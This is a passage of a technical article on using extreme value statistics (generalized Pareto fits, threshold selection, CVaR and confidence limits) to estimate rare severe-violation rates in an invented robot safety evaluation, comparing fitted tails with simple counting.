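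When the ceiling matters, the evaluator can include it in the fit. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens (2016), in *Fitting tails affected by truncation*, extended peaks over threshold to tails with a cutoff. Albrecher and Beirlant also describe tempered tails, which follow a power law at first and then decay faster, as happens when insurers inspect the largest claims more closely. Both approaches require evidence about how the tail falls off at high costs, and a test with no costs near the ceiling provides little.

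The opposite mistake, trusting a maximum that may not exist, is more dangerous for a safety evaluation. A negative estimate of ξ implies a maximum, but the true distribution may not have one. Smith and Weissman explain that the largest values from a normal distribution are best approximated by a curve with a finite maximum, although the normal distribution is unbounded. They also modeled the annual maximum temperature in Kelowna, British Columbia, taking account of the region's average summer temperature. Their model had an estimated shape of −0.21 and put the highest possible temperature for 2021 at 44.5°C, but Kelowna reached 44.6°C on June 30 of that year. Likewise, an evaluator whose fit has ξ = −0.1 and a maximum cost of 700 should not report that higher costs cannot happen.

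### Block maxima

The older method fits the generalized extreme value distribution to the highest cost in each block of episodes, which applies the theorem about maxima directly. The 2,000 test episodes could form 20 blocks of 100, leaving only 20 numbers to estimate three parameters. Each block contains five costs above 100 on average, so keeping only the highest would discard about 80 of the 100 excesses.

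If both models hold, they describe the same tail. The chance that the highest cost in n episodes is at most x is

exp(−nζ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)),

which is itself a generalized extreme value distribution with the same ξ. For blocks of 100 episodes, the running example gives a location of about 205 and a scale of about 70. The chance that a block contains a severe violation is 1.2%, whichever way the evaluator writes the model.

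Peaks over threshold is usually preferred to block maxima, but Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, argue that either method can be more accurate for independent data, depending on the distribution that generated them. For data with dependence over time, they recommend peaks over threshold for estimating quantiles and block maxima for estimating return levels. Quantiles and return levels are the same target when episodes are independent, but they differ for a continuous record in which high scores cluster.

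Peaks over threshold is the obvious choice for separate test episodes, because they have no natural blocks and the evaluator normally has every score. Block maxima suit data such as a warehouse robot's log that keeps only the worst moment of each day.

### CVaR from the fitted tail

The same fit gives the average cost of the worst episodes. Let q be the cost exceeded by a fraction α of episodes, where α is no larger than ζ, so that q is at or above the threshold. By threshold stability, excesses over q have a scale of σ + ξ(q − u), and adding their mean to q gives

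CVaR(α) = q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ), provided that ξ < 1.

For the worst 1% of episodes in the running example, q is the 100-episode return level of 205, and CVaR(0.01) is about 283. For the worst 0.1%, q is 387 and CVaR(0.001) is about 486. Direct averaging would estimate CVaR(0.001) from only two test episodes, and it could not estimate CVaR(0.0001), because 0.01% of the test set is a fifth of an episode. The fitted tail gives a CVaR(0.0001) of 741.

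The formula cannot give CVaR(0.1), the measure used in the earlier benchmark results, because only 5% of episodes exceed the threshold, which leaves half of the worst tenth outside the fit. A plain average over the 200 test episodes in the worst tenth is adequate instead.

Padoan and Rizzelli give a simpler approximation for the far tail, q/(1 − ξ) when ξ is zero or positive. In the running example, it gives 430 for the worst 0.1% instead of the full formula's 486. The approximation drops a term that is negligible only when q is very large, so an evaluator who has already fitted σ should use the full formula.

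When ξ is 1 or more, CVaR is infinite. At ξ = 1, doubling a very high cost threshold halves the probability of exceeding it, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the average, and the sum grows without limit. Albrecher and Beirlant cite large marine liability claims with an estimated ξ between 0.8 and 1.1, for which it is doubtful that a finite mean exists. If the mean is infinite, the average of observed claims would still be finite, but it would tend to keep growing as more claims came in.

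Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, restrict the fit to ξ < 1 so that the estimate is always finite. But if the best fit lies right at that limit, the estimate mostly reflects where the limit was set. They apply the method to an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown costs. Others have since used fitted tails to train policies, including Gao and colleagues, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*.

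The CVaR of the episode cost in the robot task is always finite, because that cost cannot exceed 1,000. A fitted ξ near or above 1 would therefore mean that the curve cannot be extended to this ceiling. For an unbounded score, such as the repair bill after a collision, the same estimate could be correct, and the evaluator should then report the probability of exceeding a stated bill instead of an average.

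## Choosing the threshold and stating the uncertainty

The estimate of one severe violation in 8,600 episodes depends on the evaluator's choice of 100 as the threshold. A threshold of 20, just above the mean cost of 18, would give more excesses, but many would come from ordinary episodes in which the robot clips the edge of a hazard zone. The curve could match those episodes well and still be wrong at a cost of 600. A threshold of 300 would exclude those episodes but leave only six excesses.

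A low threshold therefore biases the estimate, and a high one makes it vary more from test to test. Bai and colleagues showed this in an experiment on normally distributed values, where the true probability was 1.05 in a million. Fitting the top 1% of values gave an average estimate of 0.59 in a million, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Fitting the top 0.01% gave an average of 1.00, but the standard deviation rose to 0.75.

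A common shortcut is to set the threshold so that a fixed share of the data lies above it. Yue, Guo and colleagues consider such rules arbitrary in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025), citing earlier work that used the top 5%, 10% or 12%. Belzile and Davison say that the share should shrink as the sample grows, and that a fit needs at least about 20 excesses. In the running example, 21 episodes have a cost above 200, so 200 is about the highest usable threshold.

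### Diagnostic plots

To make a mean-excess plot, the evaluator takes a series of thresholds v, averages C − v over the episodes with a cost above v, and plots the averages against v. Where the generalized Pareto distribution holds, the points lie near a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the line rises if ξ is positive and falls if it is negative. The evaluator looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is straight.

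In the running example, the fitted line rises from 67 at a threshold of 100 to 100 at a threshold of 400. But only two test episodes had costs above 400, and the higher was 450, so the plotted average at 400 is below 50. That drop reflects only two episodes, so it is weak evidence that the tail has a maximum. A plot that keeps bending is better evidence that the thresholds are too low. A long stretch with a slope of −1 means that no episode had a cost in that range, which can indicate a separate cluster, such as episodes in which the robot got stuck.

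Belzile and Davison use 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padua to show how hard these plots are to read. Their mean-excess plot seems to settle near 50 mm, above which only a few dozen days remain. An automated version of the same check chose the lowest candidate, 13.6 mm, even though its fitted line lay below every point above 40 mm.

The parameter-stability plot uses the fact that ξ should be the same at every valid threshold. The evaluator refits the distribution at a range of thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ with their confidence intervals, often alongside the adjusted scale σ − ξv, which should also be constant. The evaluator usually chooses the lowest threshold whose estimate agrees with those at all higher thresholds. If the estimates drift steadily, the fit still depends on the threshold. In a well-known bad case, a record of 154 floods on the River Nidd in England,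 the estimate of ξ is about 0.5 at low thresholds and about −0.5 at high ones.

A plot that looks stable is weaker evidence than it seems. Neighboring estimates tend to agree because they share most of their data, and the intervals at high thresholds are too wide to rule out much. With 21 excesses, the standard error of ξ in the running example would be about 0.24, so the estimate would be compatible with anything from a finite maximum to a very heavy tail. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, simulated 1,000 values with a true threshold of 1.0, and on their plot any threshold above 0.3 looked acceptable.

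Neither plot checks whether the fitted curve matches the data. For that, the evaluator sorts the k excesses from smallest to largest and plots the j-th against the value the fit predicts for it,

(σ/ξ)((1 − j/(k + 1))^(−ξ) − 1).

If the fit is good, the points on this quantile plot lie near the diagonal. If the largest observed excesses lie above the diagonal, the real tail is heavier than the fitted one and the estimate is probably too low. If they lie below it, the real tail is lighter. Horizontal steps come from tied costs, which the evaluator can handle by treating a cost of 137, for example, as any value between 136.5 and 137.5.

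### An automated choice

Murphy and colleagues developed a method that needs no visual judgment. For each candidate threshold, it works as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the excesses, with replacement.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the new sample.
3. Compare the fitted and sample quantiles at 500 evenly spaced probabilities, and average the absolute differences.
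4. Repeat this 100 times and average the results.

The method selects the threshold with the smallest final average. The average is large for low thresholds, because the curve fits poorly, and for high ones, because a fit to only a few excesses changes a lot between samples.

On the River Nidd data, this method chose a threshold at either the bottom of the data or the 3rd percentile, regardless of which set of candidate thresholds it was given. Two competing methods chose thresholds ranging from the bottom of the data to the 80th or 90th percentile, and one of them often failed to choose a threshold at all.

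In most of Murphy and colleagues' simulations with a known threshold, however, the data changed abruptly at that threshold. Belzile and Davison consider such tests unrealistic because real tails usually change gradually, so there is no "correct threshold". In their own simulations, no method was best for every distribution, and many automated methods returned the lowest candidate threshold. Murphy and colleagues' method also returned the lowest candidate on the Padua data.

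In *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016) instead test the fit at a series of thresholds and use a stopping rule to limit false rejections. Belzile and Davison point out that the guarantees behind such rules require independent tests, but these tests reuse the same data. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) averages the predictions from several thresholds rather than choosing one, giving more weight to those that predict held-out data well.

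The choice of threshold can affect the estimate of ξ more than the final answer. Across 14 methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the Padua data, estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, while estimates of the rainfall exceeded once in 100 years ranged only from 108 to 125 mm. But the record covers 139 summers, so estimating the 100-year level required little extrapolation. In the running example, 600 is well beyond the highest observed cost, so the same spread in ξ would affect the answer much more.

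An evaluator can reasonably propose a threshold with an automated method, check the quantile plot, and report the estimated probability at several nearby thresholds. If those estimates differ by a factor of ten, the data do not support a single figure.

### The delta method on the running example

Even with a suitable threshold, 100 excesses determine σ and ξ only roughly. The delta method converts the uncertainty in these parameters into uncertainty about p by treating log p as a straight-line function of them near the best fit. Its ingredients are the large-sample variances and covariance of the estimates:

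Var(ξ) = (1 + ξ)²/k, Var(σ) = 2σ²(1 + ξ)/k, Cov(σ, ξ) = −σ(1 + ξ)/k.

With k = 100, σ = 60 and ξ = 0.1, the standard errors are 0.11 for ξ and 8.9 for σ. The covariance between the two estimates is −0.66, negative because a heavier tail with a smaller scale can fit the same excesses almost as well.

The next step is to find how strongly log p responds to each parameter. Writing z for 1 + ξ(a − u)/σ, which is 1.833 here, the two slopes are

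A = (a − u)/(σ²z) = 0.0758 for σ, and

B = (ln z)/ξ² − (a − u)/(σξz) = 15.16 for ξ.

The share of episodes above the threshold, ζ, is also an estimate, and it adds (1 − ζ)/k to the variance. The total is

Var(log p) ≈ A² Var(σ) + B² Var(ξ) + 2AB Cov(σ, ξ) + (1 − ζ)/k

≈ 0.455 + 2.781 − 1.516 + 0.010 = 1.73.

The standard error of log p is the square root of this, about 1.3. Leaving out the covariance would give 1.8. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the fitted curve rather than from ζ.

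A one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate on the log scale. The estimate of p is 1 in 8,600, and the upper limit is about 8.7 times that, or about 1 in 990. Counting gave an upper limit of 1 in 668 from the same test.

The central estimate is therefore one-thirteenth of the counting bound, but the upper limit that accounts for sampling error is about two-thirds of it. Over the planned 50,000 episodes, the estimate implies about six severe violations, while the upper limit allows about 51 and the counting bound allows 75. Unlike the counting bound, the upper limit of 1 in 990 relies on the fitted curve being right beyond the highest observed cost.

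### Profile likelihood

The delta method often performs poorly with small samples. According to *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026), its approximations can fail when there are few excesses or ξ is close to zero, and the running example has a modest number of excesses and a small ξ. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) notes that its intervals can contradict each other, because the lower limit for a long return period can fall below the one for a shorter period. In *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, Belzile and Davison (2020) tested the method on samples of 20 to 60 excesses. Upper limits that should have been too low 5% of the time were too low about 30% of the time, and 20–30% of the time after a log transformation. They tested extreme levels, not probabilities, but they advise against using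 the method for either.

Profile likelihood measures how well each possible value of p fits the data. For a given p, such as 1 in 2,000, the software finds the pair of σ and ξ with the highest log-likelihood among all pairs that produce that p. Repeating this for many values of p gives a curve that peaks at the original estimate. The two-sided 95% interval contains every p whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak, and a one-sided 95% limit uses 1.35.

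This interval can be asymmetric, which matters for extrapolation because the data usually rule out a light tail more easily than a heavy one. Belzile and Davison used 142 excesses to estimate the median of the highest daily rainfall in 50 years at an airport in Venezuela. Their estimate was 148 mm, with a profile interval from 109 to 247 mm, which extends much further above the estimate than below it.

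Unlike the delta method, a profile interval also gives the same answer whether the evaluator works with p, log p or the return level. The table shows the one-sided 95% limits for the running example. The profile likelihood calculation assumes that the 100 excesses follow the fitted curve closely.

| Method | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| Counting | 1 in 668 |
| Delta method on log p | 1 in 990 |
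| Profile likelihood, on any scale | about 1 in 1,550 |
| Delta method on the return level | about 1 in 2,400 |
| Delta method on p itself | about 1 in 2,700 |

The last version also gives a negative lower limit for p, which is impossible. On the log scale, the delta method is more cautious here than profile likelihood. Belzile and Davison saw the same pattern for the yearly probability of severe flooding in Venice, where a delta interval on a similar scale was somewhat wider than the profile interval.

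The profile limit is about 2.3 times better than counting, still far short of a factor of 13. It may also be too optimistic. With 60 excesses or fewer, estimates of ξ tend to be too low, and in Belzile and Davison's simulations the upper profile limits missed the true value more often than they should have, in some cases at least twice as often. For samples larger than about 50, they recommend a corrected version, which was about 1.25 times wider at 60 excesses.

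Profile likelihood can also fail numerically. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) reports that with 50 excesses and an extremely rare event, the software could not find the upper limit in up to 85% of runs. With about 160 excesses, it failed in at most 2%. The paper still recommends profile likelihood because it was the most reliably cautious of the three methods for high quantiles. If it fails, the paper suggests changing the threshold slightly or using the bootstrap.

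### The bootstrap and the uncertain threshold

A bootstrap imitates repeating the test. The evaluator draws 2,000 episodes from the original 2,000 with replacement, refits the tail, recalculates p, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the results is an upper limit. A parametric bootstrap instead draws new excesses from the fitted distribution. Neither version requires p to be normally distributed. In Pasche and colleagues' simulations, the bootstrap always gave a finite limit. However, its limits were sometimes too low for the rarest events, and *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* rejected the bootstrap for poor coverage.

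The bootstrap's main advantage is that it can account for uncertainty in the choice of threshold. The intervals so far use a fixed threshold of 100, although another test might have led the evaluator to choose 80 or 130. Murphy and colleagues therefore draw 200 new data sets, choose a threshold for each with their automated method, and then run a parametric bootstrap of 200 samples above each threshold. The resulting 40,000 estimates reflect uncertainty about both the threshold and the parameters.

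They tested this on their hardest case with a known threshold, using 1,000 values per data set. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 79–83% of the time when they ignored the choice of threshold, and 94–95% of the time when they accounted for it. Accounting for it made the intervals about one and a half times as wide.

If the interval for log p in the running example widened by the same factor, the profile limit would be about 1 in 660 and the delta limit about 1 in 330. These figures are rough, because Murphy and colleagues measured intervals for extreme levels, but they suggest that uncertainty about the threshold could cancel the whole advantage over counting.

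### What would tighten the limit

The evaluator can add data or assumptions. The table shows the results of applying the delta method to log p for several options. Each calculation keeps the same best fit unless the option changes it.

| Option | Upper limit on p | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1 in 990 | None |
| 8,000 episodes instead of 2,000 | 1 in 2,900 | None, if policy and conditions stay the same |
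| Prior on ξ with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05 | 1 in 2,650 | Earlier evidence about ξ applies to this policy |
| Shared ξ across five policies | 1 in 2,500 | All five tails have the same shape |
| Tail forced to end at exactly 1,000 | about 1 in 80,000 | The tail bends toward the ceiling from 100 onward |

Running more episodes is the safest option. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the standard error, and a longer test may also reveal kinds of failure that a shorter one missed.

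A prior on ξ can help as much as 6,000 extra episodes, but the result depends on the prior's mean. Raising the mean from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the limit to roughly 1 in 1,700. Belzile and Davison remark that estimates of ξ in applications are rarely below −0.3 and very often close to zero. That could justify a broad prior, but rainfall and flood data are weak evidence about robot policies. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 therefore needs evidence from similar policies on the same task.

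Pooling provides that evidence directly. Each policy keeps its own rate and scale, and only ξ is shared, so this avoids the mistake of averaging failure rates across policies. In road safety, Yue and colleagues combined near misses from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between sites. The same approach could suit policies that differ only in their training seed. It would be a poor choice if one policy sometimes got stuck and the others never did, because the pooled shape would hide that difference. The 1 in 2,500 figure also assumes that the tests are independent, which they would not be if all five policies faced the same starting layouts.

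The last row of the table shows how much an assumption can change the estimate. It requires the fitted maximum, u − σ/ξ, to equal 1,000, the highest possible episode cost. This fixes ξ at −σ/900 and leaves only σ to estimate. The fitted ξ becomes about −0.08, and the central estimate falls to about 1 in 400,000. But a maximum cost of 1,000 does not justify this curve. A robot that gets stuck early can easily have a cost of 900, and the task's rules do not make costs of 600 rare. It is more defensible to keep the original curve and cut it off at 1,000. This barely changes the limit, because even the heavy-tailed curves near the profile limit put only about a fifth of their severe violations above 1,000.

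The evaluator also has to take the ceiling from the rules of the task, because estimates of a maximum are very unstable. When Belzile and Davison studied 3,836 Italians who had reached 105, their estimate of the maximum lifespan varied between 128 and 142 years as they raised the age threshold from 105 to 106.5. At the highest threshold, the profile interval ran from 125 to 300 years.

### Errors outside the interval

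All these intervals describe sampling error, assuming the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Padoan and Rizzelli stress that this distribution is only an approximation at any finite threshold, and that treating it as exact wrongly implies that the estimates are unbiased. The bias can be large. When Murphy and colleagues applied their double bootstrap to 2,000 normally distributed values, nominal 95% intervals that allowed for the choice of threshold contained the true value only 76–87% of the time. Without that allowance, coverage was 51–75%.

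The double bootstrap also covers only a threshold chosen by a fixed rule. The stated confidence no longer applies if an evaluator tries thresholds of 60, 80, 100 and 120 and reports the one with the lowest limit, or computes both a counting bound and a fitted limit and reports whichever looks better. The evaluator should therefore write down the level of 600, the candidate thresholds, the selection rule and the type of interval before the test.

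In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan coast, causing landslides that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison report that a model fitted to the annual maxima up to 1998 gave such an event a return period of about 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more plausible figures.

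## Whether a fitted tail needs fewer episodes than counting

A fit should need fewer episodes than counting for the same accuracy, because it uses every episode above the threshold rather than only the severe violations. But two simulation studies gave conflicting results. For events of about one in a million, Bai and colleagues found that counting would need almost three times as many samples as a fit. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) found that counting needs fewer samples than a fit for probabilities of about one in a million or larger.

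### What a fit gained from a million samples

In their experiment with a million values per data set, Bai and colleagues also tested counting as an estimation method and tried data with heavier tails. Each value was the average of ten random draws from either a normal distribution or a Pareto distribution, whose tail is a power law. The table gives the mean estimate over 1,000 data sets, plus or minus its standard deviation, as a percentage of the true probability.

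| Draws | True probability | Counting | Fit to top 1% | Fit to top 0.1% | Fit to top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.05 in a million | 108 ± 100 | 56 ± 26 | 96 ± 58 | 95 ± 72 |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.2 | 1 in 10 million | 85 ± 298 | 22 ± 12 | 95 ± 81 | 128 ± 180 |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.67 | 1 in 10 million | 96 ± 322 | 97 ± 23 | 109 ± 63 | 179 ± 1,757 |

The variance of a frequency estimated by counting is inversely proportional to the number of samples. To match the variance of the fit to the top 0.1%, counting would need 2.8 million samples for the normal draws and 25 million for the heaviest tail.

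The other thresholds could be much better or much worse. With the heaviest tail, the fit to the top 1% was as accurate as counting with about 190 million samples. With ξ = 0.2, the same threshold gave an estimate below the true probability in all 1,000 repetitions. The fit to the top 0.01% used only 100 excesses, and for the heaviest tail it did worse than counting, largely because one estimate was about 500 times too high. An evaluator with only one data set cannot tell from the spread of the estimates which of these cases applies.

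The gain of 25 also comes more from the event's rarity than from the heavy tail. Both Pareto events in the table were about ten times rarer than the normal one, which hurts counting most. With Pareto draws of shape 0.5, the gain was 19 at one in 10 million but only 4.7 in a related random-walk test at about one in a million. In another test, Bai and colleagues added random noise to an image of a handwritten digit and estimated how often the noise changed a trained classifier's output. The gains at about one in a million were between three and just over five. But in one version the average estimate was 29% too high, and more samples would not remove that bias if the threshold stayed at the same quantile.

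When the probability was 1.3 in 10 billion, neither counting nor fitting a tail worked. All 1,000 counts were zero. Half of the fits to the top 1% gave a probability of about one in a billion billion or less, while the fits to the top 0.01% were on average 42 times too high. Importance sampling, where available, was far more accurate than either.

### A target of 10% error

Ahn and colleagues fixed the accuracy and asked how many samples an estimate needs in order to fall within 10% of the true probability 95% of the time.

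For counting, they give a figure of roughly 480/p. A normal approximation gives a smaller one. The relative standard error of a count from n samples is about 1/√(np), and 1.96 standard errors must equal 10%, so

n ≈ (1.96/0.1)²/p ≈ 384/p.

The sample must contain about 384 violations, which takes about 384 million samples if the probability of a violation, p, is one in a million. The inequality the paper cites gives 1,107/p samples. The paper's figure of 480 matches that inequality only if a base-10 logarithm replaces the natural one.

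A fitted tail can need far fewer episodes than counting if the analyst knows the family of distributions. For a Pareto distribution with a known minimum, the formula gives about 150,000 samples for an event with probability p of one in a million. The number grows with the square of log(1/p), so making that event ten times rarer adds only about a third.

For a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape ξ, the guarantee is much weaker. The sufficient number of samples grows as (log(1/p)/ε)^(2 + 1/ξ), where ε is the permitted relative error. At ξ = 0.5 the power is 4, so halving the permitted error multiplies the requirement by 16, compared with 4 for counting. At ξ = 0.1, as in the running example, the power is 12. Because the requirement still depends on the logarithm of 1/p, a fit needs fewer samples than counting when events are rare enough.

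These formulas give a sufficient number of samples, which may be many more than a fit needs. Ahn and colleagues therefore also ran simulations, increasing the sample until 95% of the estimates were within 10% of the true value. With data from an exact generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5, counting still needed fewer samples than the fit at probabilities of around one in a million and above. They also tried a distribution whose power-law tail includes a slowly changing logarithmic factor. At a probability of about one in a million, the fit did not reach this accuracy for any threshold they tried, even with more than a billion samples. By the normal approximation, counting would have needed 384 million.

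### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the error criterion. With a million samples, the standard deviation of Bai and colleagues' fit was 58% of the true probability, which is better than counting but far above a 10% target. If that error kept falling with the square root of the sample size, the fit would reach the target at about 130 million samples, compared with about 370 million for counting. But bias can put a strict target out of reach, because a fit that averages 56% of the true value never gets within 10% of it, however many samples the analyst adds above the same quantile.

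The estimators also differ: Bai and colleagues used maximum likelihood, while Ahn and colleagues estimated ξ with the Hill estimator, which divides the largest values by a cutoff and averages the logarithms of the results. This is exact for a pure power law, but a generalized Pareto distribution only approaches one far out in the tail. To estimate the scale, Ahn and colleagues split the data into blocks and combined the median of the block averages with their estimate of ξ. Their guarantee for this procedure requires a finite variance, which a distribution with ξ = 0.5 does not have.

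The delta method shows how well maximum likelihood should do when the fitted curve is correct. Let R = ζ/p, the number of times rarer a severe violation is than a score above the threshold. With N samples, the relative variance of a count is about 1/(Np). The fit has k = Nζ excesses, and the variance of its log p is about V/k, where

V = 1 + 2(1 + ξ)a² + (1 + ξ)²b² − 2(1 + ξ)ab,

with a = (1 − R^(−ξ))/ξ and b = (ln R − a)/ξ. Dividing the variance for counting by the variance for the fit gives a gain of R/V. The last column of the table shows how many excesses bring the standard error of the estimate down to a factor of two.

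| R | Gain at ξ = −0.1 | Gain at ξ = 0.1 | Gain at ξ = 0.5 | Excesses needed at ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 610 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 11 | 25 | 1,900 |

These values are close to Bai and colleagues' results. The top 0.1% of a normal distribution behaves like a tail with ξ near −0.1, for which the table gives a gain of 2.6, and they observed 2.8. For ξ = 0.5, they observed gains of 4.7 and 19, compared with 5.7 and 25 in the table.

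By the same calculation, maximum likelihood applied to the top 1% of Ahn and colleagues' generalized Pareto data would need about 15 million samples at a probability of one in a million, whereas their estimator needed more than 384 million. Their result for exact generalized Pareto data therefore seems to reflect their estimator more than fitting in general.

The case with a billion samples is a more serious warning because the curve itself is wrong. The local shape of that distribution falls from about 0.64 at the level exceeded by 1% of values to 0.57 at the level exceeded by one in a million, and its limit is 0.5. A generalized Pareto curve that matches the true tail at the top 1% therefore overestimates the one-in-a-million probability by about 60%. The error is about 20% if the curve starts from the top 0.1%, and about 5% from the top 0.01%. With a billion samples, the top 0.01% contains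 100,000 excesses, so maximum likelihood would probably have met the 10% target with that threshold. An evaluator with 2,000 episodes would have too few excesses above it, and would need to use a lower threshold and accept the larger bias.

In the running example, R is about 430 and the gain is 2.5. Estimating the rate of severe violations to within 10% would take 3.3 million episodes by counting and 1.3 million with a correct curve. Both are far more than the 2,000 episodes in the test.

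### Bounded scores and real systems

Ahn and colleagues analyze fitted tails only for positive shapes ξ, but the episode cost in the robot task cannot exceed 1,000, so its tail cannot have a positive shape. Their requirement for small ξ therefore does not apply to this cost, and neither does the gain of 25 in Bai and colleagues' heaviest tail. The delta method suggests that a fit gains less when ξ is negative, at least for very rare events. This method assumes that the level is well below the fitted maximum. Near that maximum, a small change in ξ can turn a positive estimate into zero.

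Carney, Kantz and Nicol (2020), in *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems*, provide some evidence about the light-tailed case. They compared a fit to block maxima with counting and two forms of importance sampling at equal computing cost, using a much longer simulation as the reference. On one system, a random process with an approximately normal distribution, the fit and counting had the same relative error at short return periods. The fit did better only at longer ones, where there were no events to count. However, they chose the block length, 10 or 100, that agreed better with the reference, and an evaluator has no such reference.

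A simpler method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the survival function, which amounts to assuming ξ = 0. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes the method's errors on several known distributions, including a bounded one. When the tail is lighter than exponential, the line tends to overestimate the worst score, which is less dangerous in a safety evaluation than underestimating it.

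The most useful test would fit the tail of a frozen policy's scores in a small set of episodes and compare the prediction with a much larger set. Schwarzer and Niekum come closest to this, using an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. They fitted the line to scores from 96 layouts and checked it on 1,920 others. But they designed the layouts so that the small set would usually lack dangerous ones, so the test shows how extrapolation fails, not how accurate it is under fair conditions. Pérez Mendoza and Godin ran their trading policies on 100,000 fresh simulated price paths, which would have been enough for a fair test, but used them to compare policies with one another.

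In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on language models. They scored each prompt by the probability that it would elicit a harmful response, fitted a line to the ten highest scores, and checked the fit on held-out prompts. From an evaluation of m prompts, they predicted how often prompts would exceed a score that fewer than one in m exceeded. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of seven with 100 prompts and six with 1,000. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest score among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

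Those conditions were favorable because the evaluation and held-out prompts came from the same generator. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the same method underestimated the worst score for all eleven models they tested. A prediction within a factor of ten can help an operator decide whether to run more tests, but it is too imprecise to show that a policy meets a required rate.

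### When to count and when to fit

Counting is better if the test is long enough to contain about eight severe violations at the rate the operator cares about. It estimates the rate to within a factor of two about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most decisions, and it requires no assumption about the tail. For a rate of one in 10,000, this takes 80,000 episodes. An evaluator who only needs to accept or reject a policy can use the counting bound with fewer episodes.

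If the test can't be long enough for counting alone, a fitted tail is worth adding, but the gain is usually modest. When severe violations are up to 1,000 times rarer than scores above the threshold, and the fitted curve has the right shape, the fit estimates their frequency about as well as counting would with 1.5 to 6 times as many episodes.

For a fitted tail to need a tenth as many episodes as counting at ξ = 0.1, severe violations have to be nearly 10,000 times rarer than scores above the threshold, and the evaluator needs about 1,900 excesses to keep the standard error to a factor of two. If 5% of episodes score above the threshold, the evaluator must test 37,000 episodes to estimate a return period of 200,000 episodes. Counting would need over 400,000 for the same precision. A heavier tail lowers these requirements, but an evaluator should not assume one for a score with an upper limit.

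How far an estimate extrapolates beyond the data is easiest to judge in episodes, because the highest score in a test typically has a return period of about the length of the test. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation*, a 2011 simulation study, treats a return period of 1.5 times the sample size as a short extrapolation and five times as a long one. Bai and colleagues got the right order of magnitude on average at ten times with 1,000 excesses, but failed at nearly 8,000 times. Belzile and Davison warn that the uncertainty "generally grows alarmingly" with the length of the return period.

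A sensible limit is therefore about five times the length of the test, or ten times if there are at least 1,000 excesses and the estimates barely change between thresholds. Beyond that, the fitted curve can help testers choose scenarios to investigate, but its probabilities should not count as evidence of safety.

In the running example, the limit of five times the test length is 10,000 episodes, which corresponds to a cost of 617. A cost of 600 is just inside the limit, but with only 100 excesses, one standard error is a factor of 3.7 in the probability. A cost of 812, which the fit predicts once in 50,000 episodes, is well outside the limit, and one standard error there is a factor of nearly nine even if the curve is correct.

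## Dangerous situations that the evaluation episodes never include

Suppose one layout in 5,000 in the invented robot task places the robot inside a ring of hazard zones, where the policy gets stuck and always has a cost of 900. A test of 2,000 episodes has a 67% chance (0.9998^2,000) of containing no such layout. The fit to the other episodes, with σ = 60 and ξ = 0.1, gives a probability of about 1 in 96,000 for a cost of 900 or more. The true probability is about 1 in 4,800, which is 20 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from this layout.

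At the level of 600 that defines a severe violation, the fitted frequency is 1 in 8,600 episodes, but the true frequency is about 1 in 3,200. Over the planned 50,000 episodes, the operator would have about 16 severe violations instead of the predicted six. Ten of the 16 would come from the ring layout, which adds only 0.18 to the mean cost.

None of the threshold plots can show this, because they all use the recorded costs. Those costs contain evidence of the clusters described earlier, but not of a layout that never occurred.

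Confidence limits from the fit have the same weakness. If the ring layout occurred once in 1,000 episodes, it would not appear in about 14% of tests, and the true rate of severe violations would be about 1 in 900. That rate is higher than both upper limits from the fit, which are 1 in 990 by the delta method and 1 in 1,550 by profile likelihood.

The counting bound of 1 in 668 still holds in both cases, because the 5% chance of error it allows includes the chance of missing a rare layout.

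In a test that includes the layout once, the highest cost is 900, far above the next highest of 450. It is better to look up what happened in that episode and treat its layout as a separate type than to refit the curve with the episode included. If the other 100 excesses follow the original curve closely, refitting raises ξ to about 0.23. The new curve then overestimates the frequency of costs above 600, at about 1 in 2,500, and underestimates the frequency of costs of 900 or more, at about 1 in 11,000.

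### Forecasting the worst input from the highest scores

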